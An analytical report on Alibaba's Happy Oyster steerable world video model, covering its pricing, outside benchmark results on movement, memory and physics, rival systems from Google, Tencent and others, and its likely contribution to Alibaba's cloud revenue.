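Unlike in an ordinary racing game, the lap counter is only part of the image. No code counts the bear's laps, so the race begins on lap three of three and nothing makes it end. The digits may change as the video runs, but only because the model has learned that such digits sometimes change. The small map isn't drawn from a full map either, and the controls are the general ones for a character on foot, with no separate brake.

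An independent developer could not sell this as a racing game, though it may be fun for a minute. Heyn concedes that such worlds lack "the consistency, control, or depth of traditional games". The admission is fairly reliable because it comes from a company with access to sell.

Readers can no longer follow the tutorial on fal. By 2 November 2026, fal's documentation for Happy Oyster carried the notice "This model is no longer supported", without explanation.

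### What it costs

fal's price had been confusing while it lasted. In July, fal listed Happy Oyster at "$0 per compute seconds", which looks like an offer of free use. But its documentation for developers stated that fal charged for streaming time when it issued a temporary pass, according to the number of seconds the pass covered. The zero most likely referred to computing on fal's own machines, which had little to do because the video went directly from the system running the model to the player. fal did not list the rate for streaming time alongside it.

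Charging in advance also meant that developers could pay for time players didn't use. A renewed pass lasted 1,800 seconds by default, so the developer would pay for half an hour even if the player left after a minute. One part of the documentation advised against long passes for this reason, while another recommended the longest one available.

Alibaba now publishes its own prices for Happy Oyster. As of 27 November 2026, Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* listed a price per second of video, with no free allowance. It also listed a third mode, Acting, without describing it. The name suggests that the user gives instructions to a character, which would suit digital companions.

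| Mode | Picture | Per second | Per minute | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure | 480p | CNY 0.20 | CNY 12 | CNY 720 |
| Acting | 480p | CNY 0.20 | CNY 12 | CNY 720 |
| Acting | 720p | CNY 0.30 | CNY 18 | CNY 1,080 |
| Directing | 480p | CNY 0.35 | CNY 21 | CNY 1,260 |
| Directing | 720p | CNY 0.55 | CNY 33 | CNY 1,980 |

These are the standard prices for Alibaba's data centre region in Virginia. Adventure costs the same in Beijing, and all three modes cost 12% to 14% more in Singapore. Alibaba lists Directing and Acting only for Virginia and Singapore, so a Chinese producer of interactive drama would apparently have to use a foreign region for the mode that suits drama best. Alibaba doesn't explain why.

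The other charges are small. Creating a world costs CNY 0.05, or CNY 2 in Directing if the developer does not supply a picture. Each instruction costs CNY 0.10 in Directing and CNY 0.05 in Acting. Alibaba does not charge for failed requests.

Three minutes of Directing at 720p, with ten instructions and no starting picture, cost CNY 102, or about $15. For CNY 120.50, a designer could spend a minute walking through each of ten different villages in Adventure. Both sums are tiny compared with the wages of the professionals involved, even if most of the results are useless.

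Steerable video is in the same price range as ordinary clips. Directing costs CNY 0.55 a second. For 720p clips with sound in Beijing, Alibaba charges CNY 0.36 a second for PixVerse V6 (another company's model), CNY 0.60 for its own Wan 2.7 and CNY 1 for Kling 4.0. A director may use up many seconds of video before getting a good shot, whether by steering live video or by requesting new clips.

The prices are much harder to reconcile with the uses Alibaba promoted in July. At the lowest rate, a user who spent half an hour a day with an AI companion would cost the app's owner CNY 360 a day, or CNY 10,800 a month. Hardly anyone would pay a subscription that covered this. Alibaba runs promotions and may offer large customers a discount, but it would take an enormous discount to bring the cost down to what subscribers would pay.

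Interactive drama could work if the producer generated each branch only once. Ten one-minute branches at 720p would cost about CNY 330 in streaming time, and the producer could show the recordings to any number of viewers. Generating the story live, separately for each viewer, would cost CNY 33 per viewer per minute. Live streaming avoids this problem because the whole audience watches the same video. An hour at 720p would cost CNY 1,980, or about 20 fen each for 10,000 viewers, although the host would probably need about twenty consecutive sessions to fill the hour.

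Players of a game can't share the cost this way, because each needs a separate stream. Chinese players spent an average of a little over CNY 500 on games in 2025, according to the industry association. That would buy about 42 minutes of Adventure. A new big-budget console game typically costs about $70, roughly the price of 40 minutes, and the buyer can play it for as long as they like.

The gap is even wider for Tencent's biggest phone games, which are free to download and earn their income from the players who buy something. Peacekeeper Elite had up to 90 million daily users in early 2026. One minute of Adventure for each of them would cost CNY 1.08 billion at Alibaba's standard price, about twice what Tencent earned per day from all its games in China that quarter. Alibaba's own cost per minute may be lower than its price, but it would have to fall very far before anyone could run a free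 game of that size on streamed video.

Alibaba Cloud's price list also includes Tripo, another developer's model, which makes 3D assets and is a cheaper way to produce game content. Turning one picture into a 3D object with a detailed surface costs CNY 3.15, the price of about 16 seconds in Adventure. For a few yuan more, Tripo can separate the object into parts or add a skeleton so that it can move. Customers pay only once for each object. Alibaba competes with Tencent more directly through Tripo than through Happy Oyster, because Tencent sells the same kind of product in its Hunyuan 3D engine.

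## What outside researchers measured, May to November 2026

At least four research teams published benchmark results for Happy Oyster between May and November 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed method for scoring them. The first scores appeared in *WBench* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) in May, followed by those in *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) in June, *StreamAV-Bench* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) in August, and *SceneMemBench* (Si, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) in November.

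Happy Oyster followed movement commands well and was unusually good at keeping a character in view. It was clearly worse than Google's Genie 3 at showing the same place again after the user looked away.

### Who ran the tests

| Team | Cases run on Happy Oyster | Control | Length of a run | AI models used as judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | 158 | Keys | Usually 20 seconds | Doubao (ByteDance), Qwen (Alibaba) |
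| Xu and colleagues | 1,006 | Keys | 10 to 60 seconds | Qwen (Alibaba) |
| Liu and colleagues | 320 | Written instructions | 180 seconds | Gemini (Google) |
| Si and colleagues | 60 | Movement commands | Up to 60 seconds | Gemini (Google) |

Several researchers work for companies with a stake in the results. Some of Ying's co-authors are at Meituan, which competes with Alibaba in food delivery and also makes video models. This does not appear to have biased the scores, since Meituan's LongCat-Video ranked last of 20 models at following movement commands. One of Liu's co-authors works at Kling, a direct rival in AI video, but the team did not test Kling's models. Si's team includes researchers at the carmaker Li Auto.

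Xu's team has the closest tie to Alibaba, since its lead authors work at AMAP, the company's map service. Its results are therefore not fully independent, though Happy Oyster did not come first in everything.

No team gave a version number for Happy Oyster. Ying's team must have used the April test version. Liu's team consulted Alibaba's product page in mid-July and used the public website, so it probably tested version 1.0. Xu's team did not date its Happy Oyster runs, but it updated its results after June, because they include LingBot-World 2.0, a model from July. Si's team noted that it could not control which version the website was running. Differences between the four sets of scores are therefore weak evidence of whether Happy Oyster improved over the year.

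### Which mode the keyboard tests used

Ying and colleagues describe the two modes differently from Alibaba. In their appendix, the user steers with the keyboard in Directing, while the model explores on its own in Wandering. According to Alibaba, the user gives instructions by text, speech or image in Directing and walks around in Wandering.

The description is probably a mistake that did not affect the runs. The team had an AI agent operate Happy Oyster's website. The agent entered the prompt, uploaded a picture, chose a first-person or third-person view, and held down each movement key for five seconds. Those are the controls of Wandering. Happy Oyster ranked second of 20 models at following the movement keys, which would be very unlikely if the keys had done nothing.

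However, the team recorded Happy Oyster's picture as 1,280 by 720 pixels, while Wandering was reportedly limited to 480p. The website may have enlarged the picture, so the resolution of a downloaded file does not show how much detail the model generated.

The mistake may have kept Happy Oyster out of some tests. *WBench* also tested whether models could carry out written instructions, such as starting the rain or lowering a drawbridge, but only on models it classed as text-driven. Happy Oyster therefore has no scores for these tasks, although Alibaba's Wan 2.7 does. Happy Oyster's actual Directing mode accepts such instructions, so it could in principle have been included.

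### Main scores from the keyboard tests

The table gives scores out of 100 for Happy Oyster and its two most relevant rivals. HY-World 1.5 is Tencent's streaming model from December 2025. The figures from Xu's team are for first-person views.

| Measure and team | Happy Oyster | Genie 3 | HY-World 1.5 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement, Ying and colleagues | 85.1 | 73.3 | 87.5 | HY-World 1.5 |
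| Movement, Xu and colleagues | 88.2 | 76.3 | 87.4 | Matrix-Game 3.0 (91.3) |
| Return to a place, Ying and colleagues | 75.8 | 78.4 | 84.9 | HY-World 1.5 |
| Return to a place, Xu and colleagues | 58.0 | 72.1 | 62.0 | Genie 3 |
| Picture quality and stability, Xu and colleagues | 66.5 | 66.2 | 66.1 | SANA-WM-AR (74.4) |
| Physics, Ying and colleagues | 63.5 | 65.7 | 66.3 | Wan 2.7 (71.8) |
| Physics, Xu and colleagues | 61.4 | 66.7 | 40.4 | Genie 3 |

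The two teams measured these things in different ways, so scores are comparable along a row but not down a column.

### Obeying movement commands

To score movement, Ying and colleagues used software that works out the camera's position in each frame of the finished video. They compared this path with an ideal path for the same key presses. The ideal path adjusts to how far the camera moved, so slow movement does not lower the score.

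The position error is the average distance between the two paths, divided by the length of the walk. The rotation error is the average difference in angle, divided by the total turn. The team also measured consistency, meaning whether a key produced the same movement each time and whether opposite keys produced opposite movements. It combined them as follows:

accuracy = 1 − (position error + rotation error) ÷ 2

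movement score = (accuracy + consistency) ÷ 2

Suppose a player walks 10 metres, averaging 1 metre off the ideal line, then turns 90 degrees with an average error of 9 degrees. Both relative errors are 0.1, so accuracy is 0.9. With a consistency of 0.8, the movement score is 0.85, or 85 out of 100, which is almost exactly Happy Oyster's average.

Tencent's older Hunyuan-GameCraft scored only 67.8. The nine models that took commands as text, most of them ordinary video generators, averaged 67.6. For these models, the team generated a new clip for each command, starting from the last frame of the previous clip. Alibaba's Wan 2.7 scored 66.0 this way, although it was far better than Happy Oyster at showing the scene described in the prompt. A studio that wants to walk through a scene has good reason to prefer Happy Oyster to a series of linked Wan clips.

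Xu and colleagues also checked whether the movement in every group of four frames was exactly what the keys commanded. The overall path can't show this, because a model that responds to a key a second late and then moves too fast still ends up in the right place. Happy Oyster passed this check 86% of the time, HY-World 1.5 83% and Genie 3 62%. Happy Oyster and Genie 3 had almost identical scores for the overall path, so a player would reach about the same spot with either, but Genie 3's camera would more often lag or drift on the way.

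Happy Oyster also lost little accuracy in longer runs. Its movement score was 2% lower in runs of 30 to 60 seconds than in runs of up to 15 seconds, while HY-World 1.5's was 17% lower.

### Keeping the character in view

Third-person games need the character to stay on screen and move continuously. Xu's team counted a run as controllable if its software could follow the character throughout, without the character vanishing, jumping to another place or suddenly changing size. Happy Oyster failed this test in 17 of 476 third-person runs, Genie in 77 and HY-World 1.5 in 287.

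The team multiplied each model's overall third-person score by the share of its runs that were controllable. This put Happy Oyster first with 70.7, ahead of Genie with 61.9. Without the multiplication, Genie would have led by 73.8 to 73.3. The adjustment is reasonable, because a game is unplayable if its hero disappears, but it moved a product from the lead authors' own company into first place.

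Ying's team found a similar advantage with a simpler test of how consistently the character stays in the same part of the picture. Happy Oyster scored 75.0, compared with 62.5 for HY-World 1.5, 54.5 for Genie and 17.9 for Hunyuan-GameCraft. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on Alibaba's involvement.

Happy Oyster also came first in the Xu test for keeping a character's appearance consistent. An AI judge scored cut-out pictures of the character from each third-person run on whether the face, body and clothes stayed the same. Happy Oyster scored 81.1, compared with 78.0 for Genie and 67.5 for HY-World 1.5. This is consistent with the Chinese press account in June that the system stores a reference for each important character, although the test cannot show what caused the result.

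### Returning to the same place

Researchers test whether a place stays the same while off screen by moving the camera away and then back. Ying's team found the frame in which the camera was closest to its starting position and measured how much that frame resembled the first one.

A model can score well on this test by barely moving the view, so the table above uses a version of the score that falls if the view never changes. This correction lowered the score of LingBot-World, a model from Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, from 92.7 to 67.1. Happy Oyster's score fell only from 77.7 to 75.8 because its view did move away and come back.

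Xu's team compared shapes instead of single frames. It split each video at the point where the camera turned back and built a cloud of 3D points from each half. The comparison has two parts. Retention shows how much of the old scene is there on return:

retention = normal gap between points ÷ average distance from an old point to the nearest new one

The score cannot go above 1. If points in the old cloud normally lie 5 centimetres apart and the average old point is 10 centimetres from its nearest new neighbour, retention is 0.5. The other part measures from the new points to the old ones, and falls when the model has added things. Happy Oyster did worse on retention, scoring 55 out of 100, than on not adding things, where it scored 71.

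Memory scores were much lower in longer runs. Happy Oyster scored 67 in runs of up to 15 seconds but 41 in runs of 30 to 60 seconds. Genie's score fell from 80 to 62, and HY-World 1.5's from 77 to 38. Happy Oyster lost 38% of its score, close to the average loss of 37% across all 12 models, even though a minute is a short time in a game.

Si and colleagues tested more than a return along the same path, using 60 cases split evenly among four camera movements. They used Gemini to compare the first frame with the frame on return and score appearance, such as colours and materials, and layout from 0 to 1. The table gives the appearance scores first, then the layout scores. HY-WorldPlay is the model behind Tencent's HY-World 1.5.

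| Camera movement | Happy Oyster | Genie 3 | HY-WorldPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn away, then turn back | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.97 / 0.97 |
| Turn in a full circle | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.38 / 0.39 |
| Walk forward, then look back | 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.44 / 0.30 | 0.33 / 0.29 |
| Look at the same thing from a new spot | 0.59 / 0.49 | 0.86 / 0.74 | 0.53 / 0.48 |

In the game about a child who goes missing from a mountain village, the player stands in the square facing the bakery and turns in a full circle to look for clues. On the team's scale, 0.5 means that matching and mismatching parts of the scene roughly balance. In Happy Oyster the player would usually recognise the village, because the separate score for showing the same place was 0.87. But the bakery might now have a different door, or the well might be on the bakery's other side. If a window that was open before the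 turn was now closed, the player could not tell whether somebody had closed it or the model had failed to reproduce it.

Walking down a lane and looking back would be even more confusing. Happy Oyster's layout score of 0.19 means only small parts of the view matched, and even Genie scored only 0.30. A player who tried to find the way back by landmarks would often get lost.

Steering mistakes also affect these scores. If the camera turns 300 degrees instead of 360, the layout will look wrong even if the model's memory of the square is perfect. Si's team separated memory from steering in another test by having models continue the same recorded video, but it ran that test only on six models whose weights it could download.

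Gemini's scores may also be biased towards Genie, because Google makes both. Two people compared the same videos in pairs without seeing the scores, and their choices matched Gemini's in 76% to 80% of comparisons overall. For the look back down the lane, agreement fell to 58% on appearance and 62% on layout. Xu's 3D comparison, which did not use Gemini, also put Genie well ahead of Happy Oyster in first-person memory, so bias is unlikely to explain the gap.

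Poor memory is common among these models. *WorldProbe* (2026), in which an AI agent explores generated worlds for up to three minutes, found that spatial memory was weak across ten models, even where the picture stayed good. *R2M-Bench* (2026) found that video models which look up stored images did best when the camera returned to an earlier view, but did not establish that the lookup was the reason. HY-WorldPlay also looks up earlier frames, which may be why it did so well when the camera simply turned back.

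### Whether the picture gets worse

Xu's team measured decay by scoring the picture in overlapping three-second stretches and comparing the best with the worst:

drift = (best score − worst score) ÷ best score

In first-person runs of 60 seconds, Happy Oyster's drift was about 26% for technical quality, such as sharpness and noise, and 25% for how attractive the picture looked. HY-World 1.5 drifted more, at 33% and 44%. Genie had the lowest drift in attractiveness, at 20%.

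Happy Oyster's picture tended to get worse around the fifth second of a one-minute run and then partly recover, so a player might notice a soft or muddy patch soon after starting. Its technical quality was also low to begin with, averaging 49 out of 100 across all the first-person runs, the second-lowest of 12 models. An enlarged 480p picture might account for some of that, but other models that produce 480p video scored higher.

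Only Liu and colleagues provide evidence on three-minute videos. In half of their cases, they gave a single description and let the video run. In these cases, the visual quality scores that Gemini gave Happy Oyster's videos changed by an average of 0.42 points between the first and last 30 seconds, compared with an average of about 0.36 across all 13 systems. Happy Oyster was slightly less steady than average over the length that Alibaba advertised for Directing. However, it ranked first at showing what the description asked for, scoring 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.2 for the next best system.

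### Walls, falls and shadows

The two physics tests give very different results for Tencent's HY-World 1.5 because they measure different things. Ying's team had AI judges check frames from ordinary walks for objects that vanished, effects without a cause and bodies that passed through each other. Happy Oyster, Genie and HY-World 1.5 scored within three points of one another.

Xu's team deliberately tested situations where models were likely to fail. Its 60-second runs often send the user straight at a wall, off a raised edge or across steps. The model passes or fails each such case. In first-person view, Happy Oyster passed 45.5% of these mechanics tests, Genie 61.5% and HY-World 1.5 none. No downloadable model reached 8%.

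The most worrying result for game designers is that Happy Oyster would break the rules in more than half of the cases where a player walked into a wall, stepped off a ledge or met a similar obstacle. For example, the camera might pass through solid stone. The exact percentage is uncertain because the team had at most 56 first-person cases for mechanics, reflections and shadows combined, and it excluded runs in which the camera had not moved properly.

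Happy Oyster did better in third-person view, passing 52% of the mechanics tests, but Genie passed 71%. Happy Oyster beat Genie on reflections and shadows in both views, and every other model tested in third-person view. That suits film makers, because a wrong shadow can spoil a shot, while a director can avoid some mechanics errors by keeping actors away from walls.

Xu's team also noticed that Genie was less likely to let the user through a wall when the picture showed a gun or a cup in the user's hand. The team took this as a sign that such models, including Happy Oyster, may rely partly on what similar training videos looked like. A designer could apparently make a wall harder to pass through by putting something in the player's hand, which isn't necessary in a game engine.

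### Changing the story by text

Liu's team tested Happy Oyster the way a director or a writer of interactive drama would use it. In each of 160 cases, the team started a scene from a written description, then sent five new instructions, one every 30 seconds. The team did not name the mode it used, but three minutes of written instructions match Directing mode.

Gemini judged whether the main change in each instruction happened. Happy Oyster made 52% of the visual changes and 49% of the sound changes, both the best results among 13 systems. The next best system made 35% of the visual changes.

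Successful visual changes took an average of 14.5 seconds to appear. This figure is better evidence that directors have to wait than of how long the model takes to start reacting, because it probably includes the time an event needs to unfold, such as a guard crossing a platform before opening a gate. It therefore may not contradict Alibaba's claim that the world in Directing "responds immediately". Every system took more than ten seconds by this measure, which matched human judgements less closely than any other the team checked.

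The 13 systems were generally better at making a character do something than at changing an object or the surroundings, so a director would probably have more success asking for a guard to turn round than for rain to start.

In interactive drama, the model must also use earlier events. If a character hides a letter in the first minute, an instruction in the third might require her to fetch it. Happy Oyster scored 2.8 out of 5 on instructions that depended on earlier events. No system scored higher, so writers could not yet rely on any of them to follow such instructions correctly.

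Happy Oyster had the best sound quality in the test. Ten of its rivals made silent video and got their sound from HunyuanVideo-Foley, a separate Tencent model. The test did not include Genie or any of Tencent's world models, so it does not show whether those would have followed written instructions better.

### What the tests leave out

Nobody published a measurement of the delay between pressing a key in Happy Oyster and seeing the camera move. Ying's team listed Happy Oyster only as "real-time streaming", and Xu's team left its speed blank. For a shooter such as Tencent's Delta Force, that delay could matter more than any score above.

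The keyboard tests also cover only walking and looking. *World Agent* (2026) describes long-run checks of video world models as still "visual and geometric". Xu's team acknowledges its benchmark leaves out attacking, jumping and handling objects. Version 1.0 added several of these actions in June, but nobody has tested how reliably they work.

Testing game rules would require a different method. *World Agent* suggests one. It gives a language model a finished world whose facts are stored as data, has the model keep that world running, and compares the result with answers fixed in advance. A similar test for Happy Oyster might give the player 40 coins, have the player spend 15, and check ten minutes later whether 25 remain. The four teams had no such facts to check because they worked only from the picture and sound.

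Each run had one user and began with a new world, so the tests did not measure whether two players would see the same bridge fall, or whether it would still be down when a player returned the next day.

No one measured whether Happy Oyster is fun, either. A world can respond correctly to every key press and still give the player nothing to do. All three outside teams compared their scores with human opinions, and Ying's team recruited 400 people for this, but those people watched recordings and chose the better one instead of playing.

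The teams did not report what an hour of use cost or how many attempts a professional would need to get a usable result. A film maker planning a scene can throw away bad takes, which a game player cannot do, so the cost of a good minute matters more to the film maker than the average quality of all minutes.

The only Tencent world models in these comparisons were ones that stream video. No team compared Happy Oyster with HY-World 2.0, and the usual scores would not make that comparison useful, since a game engine keeps the walls in HY-World 2.0's scenes in place. A small studio choosing between the two would learn more from a test that gave both the same painting and timed how long it took to get a playable level from each.

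## August to December 2026: newer rivals and the evidence on revenue

Alibaba Cloud still listed prices for Happy Oyster at the end of November 2026, but there is hardly any public evidence of who was using it. News searches for August to early December, under the product's English and Chinese names, returned nothing later than the 19 July reports by IT之家 and others on the limited test for developers. Searches also returned no evidence of a version 2.0, a general sale, named customers, user numbers, or any finished game, film or drama made with Happy Oyster.

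The price list suggests that Alibaba was still working on the product. It included Acting, a mode missing from the July reports. It also offered no free allowance, so developers could probably buy access in the ordinary way by then. However, fal had stopped supporting Happy Oyster by early November.

Studios rarely announce which tools they plan with, so a director could have tried out a whole film in Happy Oyster without it being reported. The AI companions and interactive dramas that Alibaba promoted in July would be harder to miss, because they need an audience, and both Alibaba and the app's owner would have had good reason to publicise a success. More than four months later, no such app had been named, which suggests that these uses had not caught on.

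### What Happy Oyster could add to Alibaba's revenue

None of the coverage gives a revenue figure for Happy Oyster, and even strong growth in Alibaba's cloud revenue would not show that the product was selling. Cloud revenue was already growing by 36% a year at the end of 2025, before Happy Oyster existed, and further growth could come from the Qwen models, ordinary servers or the price rises of April 2026.

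The published prices allow an estimate of how much use would make a difference to revenue. One per cent of Alibaba's cloud revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was RMB433 million. At RMB720 an hour, the standard price of Adventure mode, that equals about 600,000 hours of video in a quarter, or 13,000 people each playing for half an hour a day. Reaching one per cent of Wu's $100 billion target would take a little over 52,000 such people.

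These are small audiences for a consumer app, but subscriptions could hardly cover the listed price. If Alibaba cut the price by 90%, the app's owner would still pay more than CNY 1,000 a month per person, and Alibaba would need ten times as many people to earn the same amount.

Film makers and game designers, the market that Alibaba named in April, can afford the listed price but need much less video. If 1,000 studios each used ten hours of Directing at 720p every month, Alibaba would earn about CNY 59 million a quarter, or 0.14% of its cloud revenue, which is too little to matter much to Wu's target. The market that Alibaba named in July is large enough, but its customers could not afford the product at these prices.

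### Google's Genie 4

Happy Oyster's best-known rival, Google's Genie, improved considerably in the autumn. Google announced Genie 4 on 28 October and made it available only to selected testers. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it was the company's first real-time world model to generate sound. Google says the sound ranges from background noise to characters' dialogue and adapts as the scene develops, as quoted in *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026) on the Japanese news site らぼまる.

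Genie 4 users can also type a new prompt during a session to change the world while they steer a character through it with a keyboard or mouse. A designer could walk through the mountain village and start a snowstorm on the way. Happy Oyster already had sound and mid-session instructions, but in April its users could not combine these instructions with walking around.

Google moved quickly from testing to sale. On 18 November, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced access for eligible subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's most expensive consumer plan. Members of the cheaper Pro plan could join a waitlist. A day later, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (Google, 2026) offered the model to developers at 720p. Genie 4 reached an API 22 days after its announcement, while Happy Oyster took about three months to reach a limited test.

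In January, Engadget's *Google's Project Genie lets you create your own 3D interactive worlds* put the price of AI Ultra at $250 a month. The $125 price in other reports was probably an introductory offer. At Alibaba's standard price, $250 would buy less than two and a half hours of Adventure. The comparison is rough, because AI Ultra includes other Google products and Google can limit how much each subscriber uses. The comparison also applies only to individuals, because a company that builds Genie 4 into its own app has to use the API.

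Google had been widening its audience since the spring. In May it opened Project Genie to AI Ultra subscribers outside the United States and added worlds that draw on Street View, its collection of street photographs (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026, *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*). These worlds compete with Happy Oyster in virtual tourism, one of the uses the Chinese press had suggested for it, at least for places that Google has photographed.

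China blocks Google's services, which gives Happy Oyster some protection at home. However, Alibaba was selling Directing and Acting only through Virginia and Singapore, mainly to customers who could choose Genie 4 instead.

The outside tests that compared Happy Oyster with Google's product used Genie 3, which was already better than Happy Oyster at showing the same place again. *给世界模型装上“生成式显卡”！Code World Model 2.0实现30分钟一镜到底* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, said that using Genie 4 fell somewhat short of expectations. This is weak evidence, because the article appeared several hours before Google opened Genie 4 to subscribers and its main purpose was to present a competing system.

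### Tencent's WorldCrafter

Tencent also returned to streamed video after releasing HY-World 2.0. *WorldCrafter* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from ARC Lab, a research group within Tencent's games division. The model addresses a problem that outside researchers had found in Happy Oyster, which often changed a place while the user was looking elsewhere.

WorldCrafter stores the video it has made, along with the camera's position and direction for each frame. When the user is about to move, it picks earlier frames that together cover as much of the coming view as possible. HY-WorldPlay, Tencent's older model, instead ranks frames by how similar their viewpoints are to the new one, so it can pick several nearly identical frames of the front of the bakery and none of the side.

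An encoder then compresses the chosen frames into a summary of the scene. The encoder comes from a system that makes new views of a place from photographs, so it had already learned how the same object looks from different positions. From this summary, WorldCrafter extracts only what is relevant to the new viewpoint. The extract is always the same size, so the computation for each stretch of video does not grow as the walk gets longer.

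To test this, the team collected 145 starting pictures, some of them from Happy Oyster and Project Genie. It ran each model along five camera routes per picture, producing 725 videos per model, and compared the footage from the camera's first visit to a place with that from its return. The faster version of WorldCrafter reached a PSNR of 20.9 decibels and HY-WorldPlay reached 13.0, so WorldCrafter's average squared error was about one sixth as large. Lyra 2.0, the best of the seven other rivals, scored 14.1.

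Yu and colleagues did not test Happy Oyster, but in the tests by Si and colleagues, both Happy Oyster and HY-WorldPlay had done badly when the camera turned in a full circle or looked back after a walk. A large lead over HY-WorldPlay makes it plausible that Tencent was now ahead of Alibaba in this respect.

WorldCrafter is still some way from being a commercial game. It produces 16 frames a second on a machine with four graphics chips, which is slower than film. The user controls only a camera and has nothing to fight or collect. Nothing so far links the model to a released Tencent game. Better memory would keep the bakery in place, but the model would still not keep track of whether the player had found the clue inside.

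### Rules in code, pictures from a video model

Chen, Lin and Zhang argue in *Code World Model* (2026) that more video will not easily fix this, because video shows what happened but not the rule that caused it. Even footage of a game leaves out the code that produced it. The footage may include thousands of sword blows, some of which miss, but not the number that sets the sword's reach. A model has to infer the rule from the results, many of which occur off screen or much later.

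Their main example is a player who assassinates a city's ruler and leaves. The death should affect who takes power, how trade develops and how hundreds of characters behave, even while the player is far away. A program can record that the ruler is dead, and its other parts can react to that fact.

Chen and colleagues therefore have code run the world and use a video model only to draw it. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits programs, determines what a major event should lead to and changes the code to match. The code handles routine matters such as movement and collisions without calling the agent each time. In the sword fight, the code would check the distance to the opponent and calculate whether the blow lands, and the video model would show the hit or the miss.

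*Zing-1.0* (2026), a technical report from the developer SeedLeap.ai, presents a fuller version of this design that people can play. In outline, it works in two steps:

rules(current state, player's action) → new state

video model(sketch of new state, reference pictures) → picture

Happy Oyster uses one learned model for both steps, whereas Zing-1.0 handles the first in a game engine called WorldKit. When the player presses a key, WorldKit works out what happens under the rules and sketches the result in simple shapes and plain colours. The video model receives the sketch but not the key press. If the player walks into a wall, WorldKit stops the character and sends the video model a sketch of the character standing at the wall.

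The second step uses an adapted version of MiniMax-H3, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax. The model takes the layout and movement from the sketch, and the appearance from a written description and reference pictures of the place and its characters. It then adds the shadows, reflections and surface detail that the sketch lacks.

For the game about the missing child, a coding agent could build the bakery as a plain block, place the well beside it and program the clues. WorldKit supplies ready-made characters, cameras and controls, which are difficult to get right. Its human figure has a skeleton with 101 joints. The studio could then turn the mountain village into a fishing village by changing the reference pictures, without changing the clues or rules.

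This removes the most serious faults of using video alone for a game. The bakery has fixed coordinates, a purse can hold exactly 40 coins, and a program can save both for the next day. But small details that appear in neither the sketch nor the reference pictures, such as the lettering on a sign, could change when the player looks away. The video model could also draw a closed door as slightly open, which would mislead the player because the engine would still treat it as closed.

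Another weakness of Zing-1.0 is that players' text prompts change the picture but not WorldKit's record of the world. If a player types that the bridge collapses, the video may show it falling into the river while the engine still has an intact bridge and lets the character walk across. In the design by Chen and colleagues, the coding agent would change the code as well. Their preliminary evidence showed that an agent can alter a simple world and that the video model generally follows the sketch, but they had not yet built a large world whose events unfold over many hours.

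The design does not solve the cost problem either. Zing-1.0 uses three of Nvidia's data-centre chips, one H200 and two H100s, to produce just under 24 frames a second at 832 by 480 pixels, close to Adventure's picture size.

Two other Chinese releases used the same approach that autumn. In November Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group released Code World Model 2.0 with Westlake University and Zhejiang University. 机器之心 reported a demonstration in which a person steers a racing car with a game controller for 30 minutes without a cut or a restart. Adventure runs for just over a minute. The developers chose the demonstration, so it does not show how often such a run fails. In Code World Model 2.0, a program supplies a simple model of the car and track, and the video model covers it with realistic surfaces. The lap counter in fal's kart race was only part of the video image, but a program like this could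 count the laps and end the race.

The other release came from VAST, whose Tripo 3D models Alibaba Cloud resells. In October it made its real-time video model EdenLive open-source, according to 爱范儿's *从一句话到一个能玩的世界，VAST 把整条链路开源了* (2026). EdenLive can redraw a rough 3D scene, a 2D scene or recorded video in another style, while separate software handles the rules. In a comparison of 45 long videos judged by a Google model, its larger version scored about 200 Elo points higher than a rival called AgentGarten at following the original, equivalent to winning roughly three comparisons in four.

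These systems need a working game, which a person or coding agent must first build and test, whereas Happy Oyster needs only a sentence or a picture. That effort would be wasted for a director planning a shot, but a games studio mostly wants to test the rules, so it has good reason to prefer a system that includes them.

### Free models and what a closed one can charge

Competition also came from inside Alibaba. Its map service, AMAP, worked with Tsinghua University on *LongForcing* (2026), which deals with the small errors that build up as a streaming model continues its own video. The team lists its model among open-source systems.

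Developers often train a fast "student" model to match a slower "teacher". In the usual method, the teacher evaluates only a few seconds of the student's own video. If 10% of runs go wrong within five seconds and 40% within twenty, a five-second evaluation misses the 30% that go wrong later. LongForcing uses a teacher that can evaluate a longer stretch, 321 frames in these experiments. In a test on a small model, this raised the score for following movement commands in one-minute runs by 23.9 points, or 37%.

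The table compares the larger LongForcing model with others in one-minute, third-person runs. The team multiplied the scores by the share of controllable runs, as Xu and colleagues did.

| Model | Maker | Controllable runs, of 99 | Movement score | Picture score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Oyster | Alibaba | 96 | 84.0 | 65.6 |
| LongForcing | AMAP (Alibaba) | 87 | 76.8 | 57.9 |
| Genie 3 | Google | 79 | 69.7 | 56.3 |
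| LingBot-World 2.0 | Ant Group | 40 | 36.1 | 28.4 |
| HY-World 1.5 | Tencent | 29 | 24.9 | 19.1 |

Happy Oyster's lead in movement comes from its reliability. Without the multiplication, all five models would score between 85 and 89. Although LongForcing is the smallest of the free models, it came much closer to Happy Oyster than the others did. The comparison leaves out memory for places. AMAP researchers led the work on both the benchmark and the model.

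LongForcing also takes fairly little compute to reproduce. The team started from Wan 2.2, a free Alibaba video model, and the last stage of training took 1,000 steps on eight chips. Other developers can apply the method to their own models, so Happy Oyster's advantage in one-minute runs may not last long.

A free model limits what Alibaba can charge, because customers can rent chips and run that model without a licence from Alibaba. If a system needs three chips for each user, as Zing-1.0 does, and each chip rents for $5 an hour, an hour of video would cost about CNY 100, compared with CNY 720 for Adventure. The $5 rent is an assumption, but at three times that rate the customer would still pay less than half of Alibaba's price.

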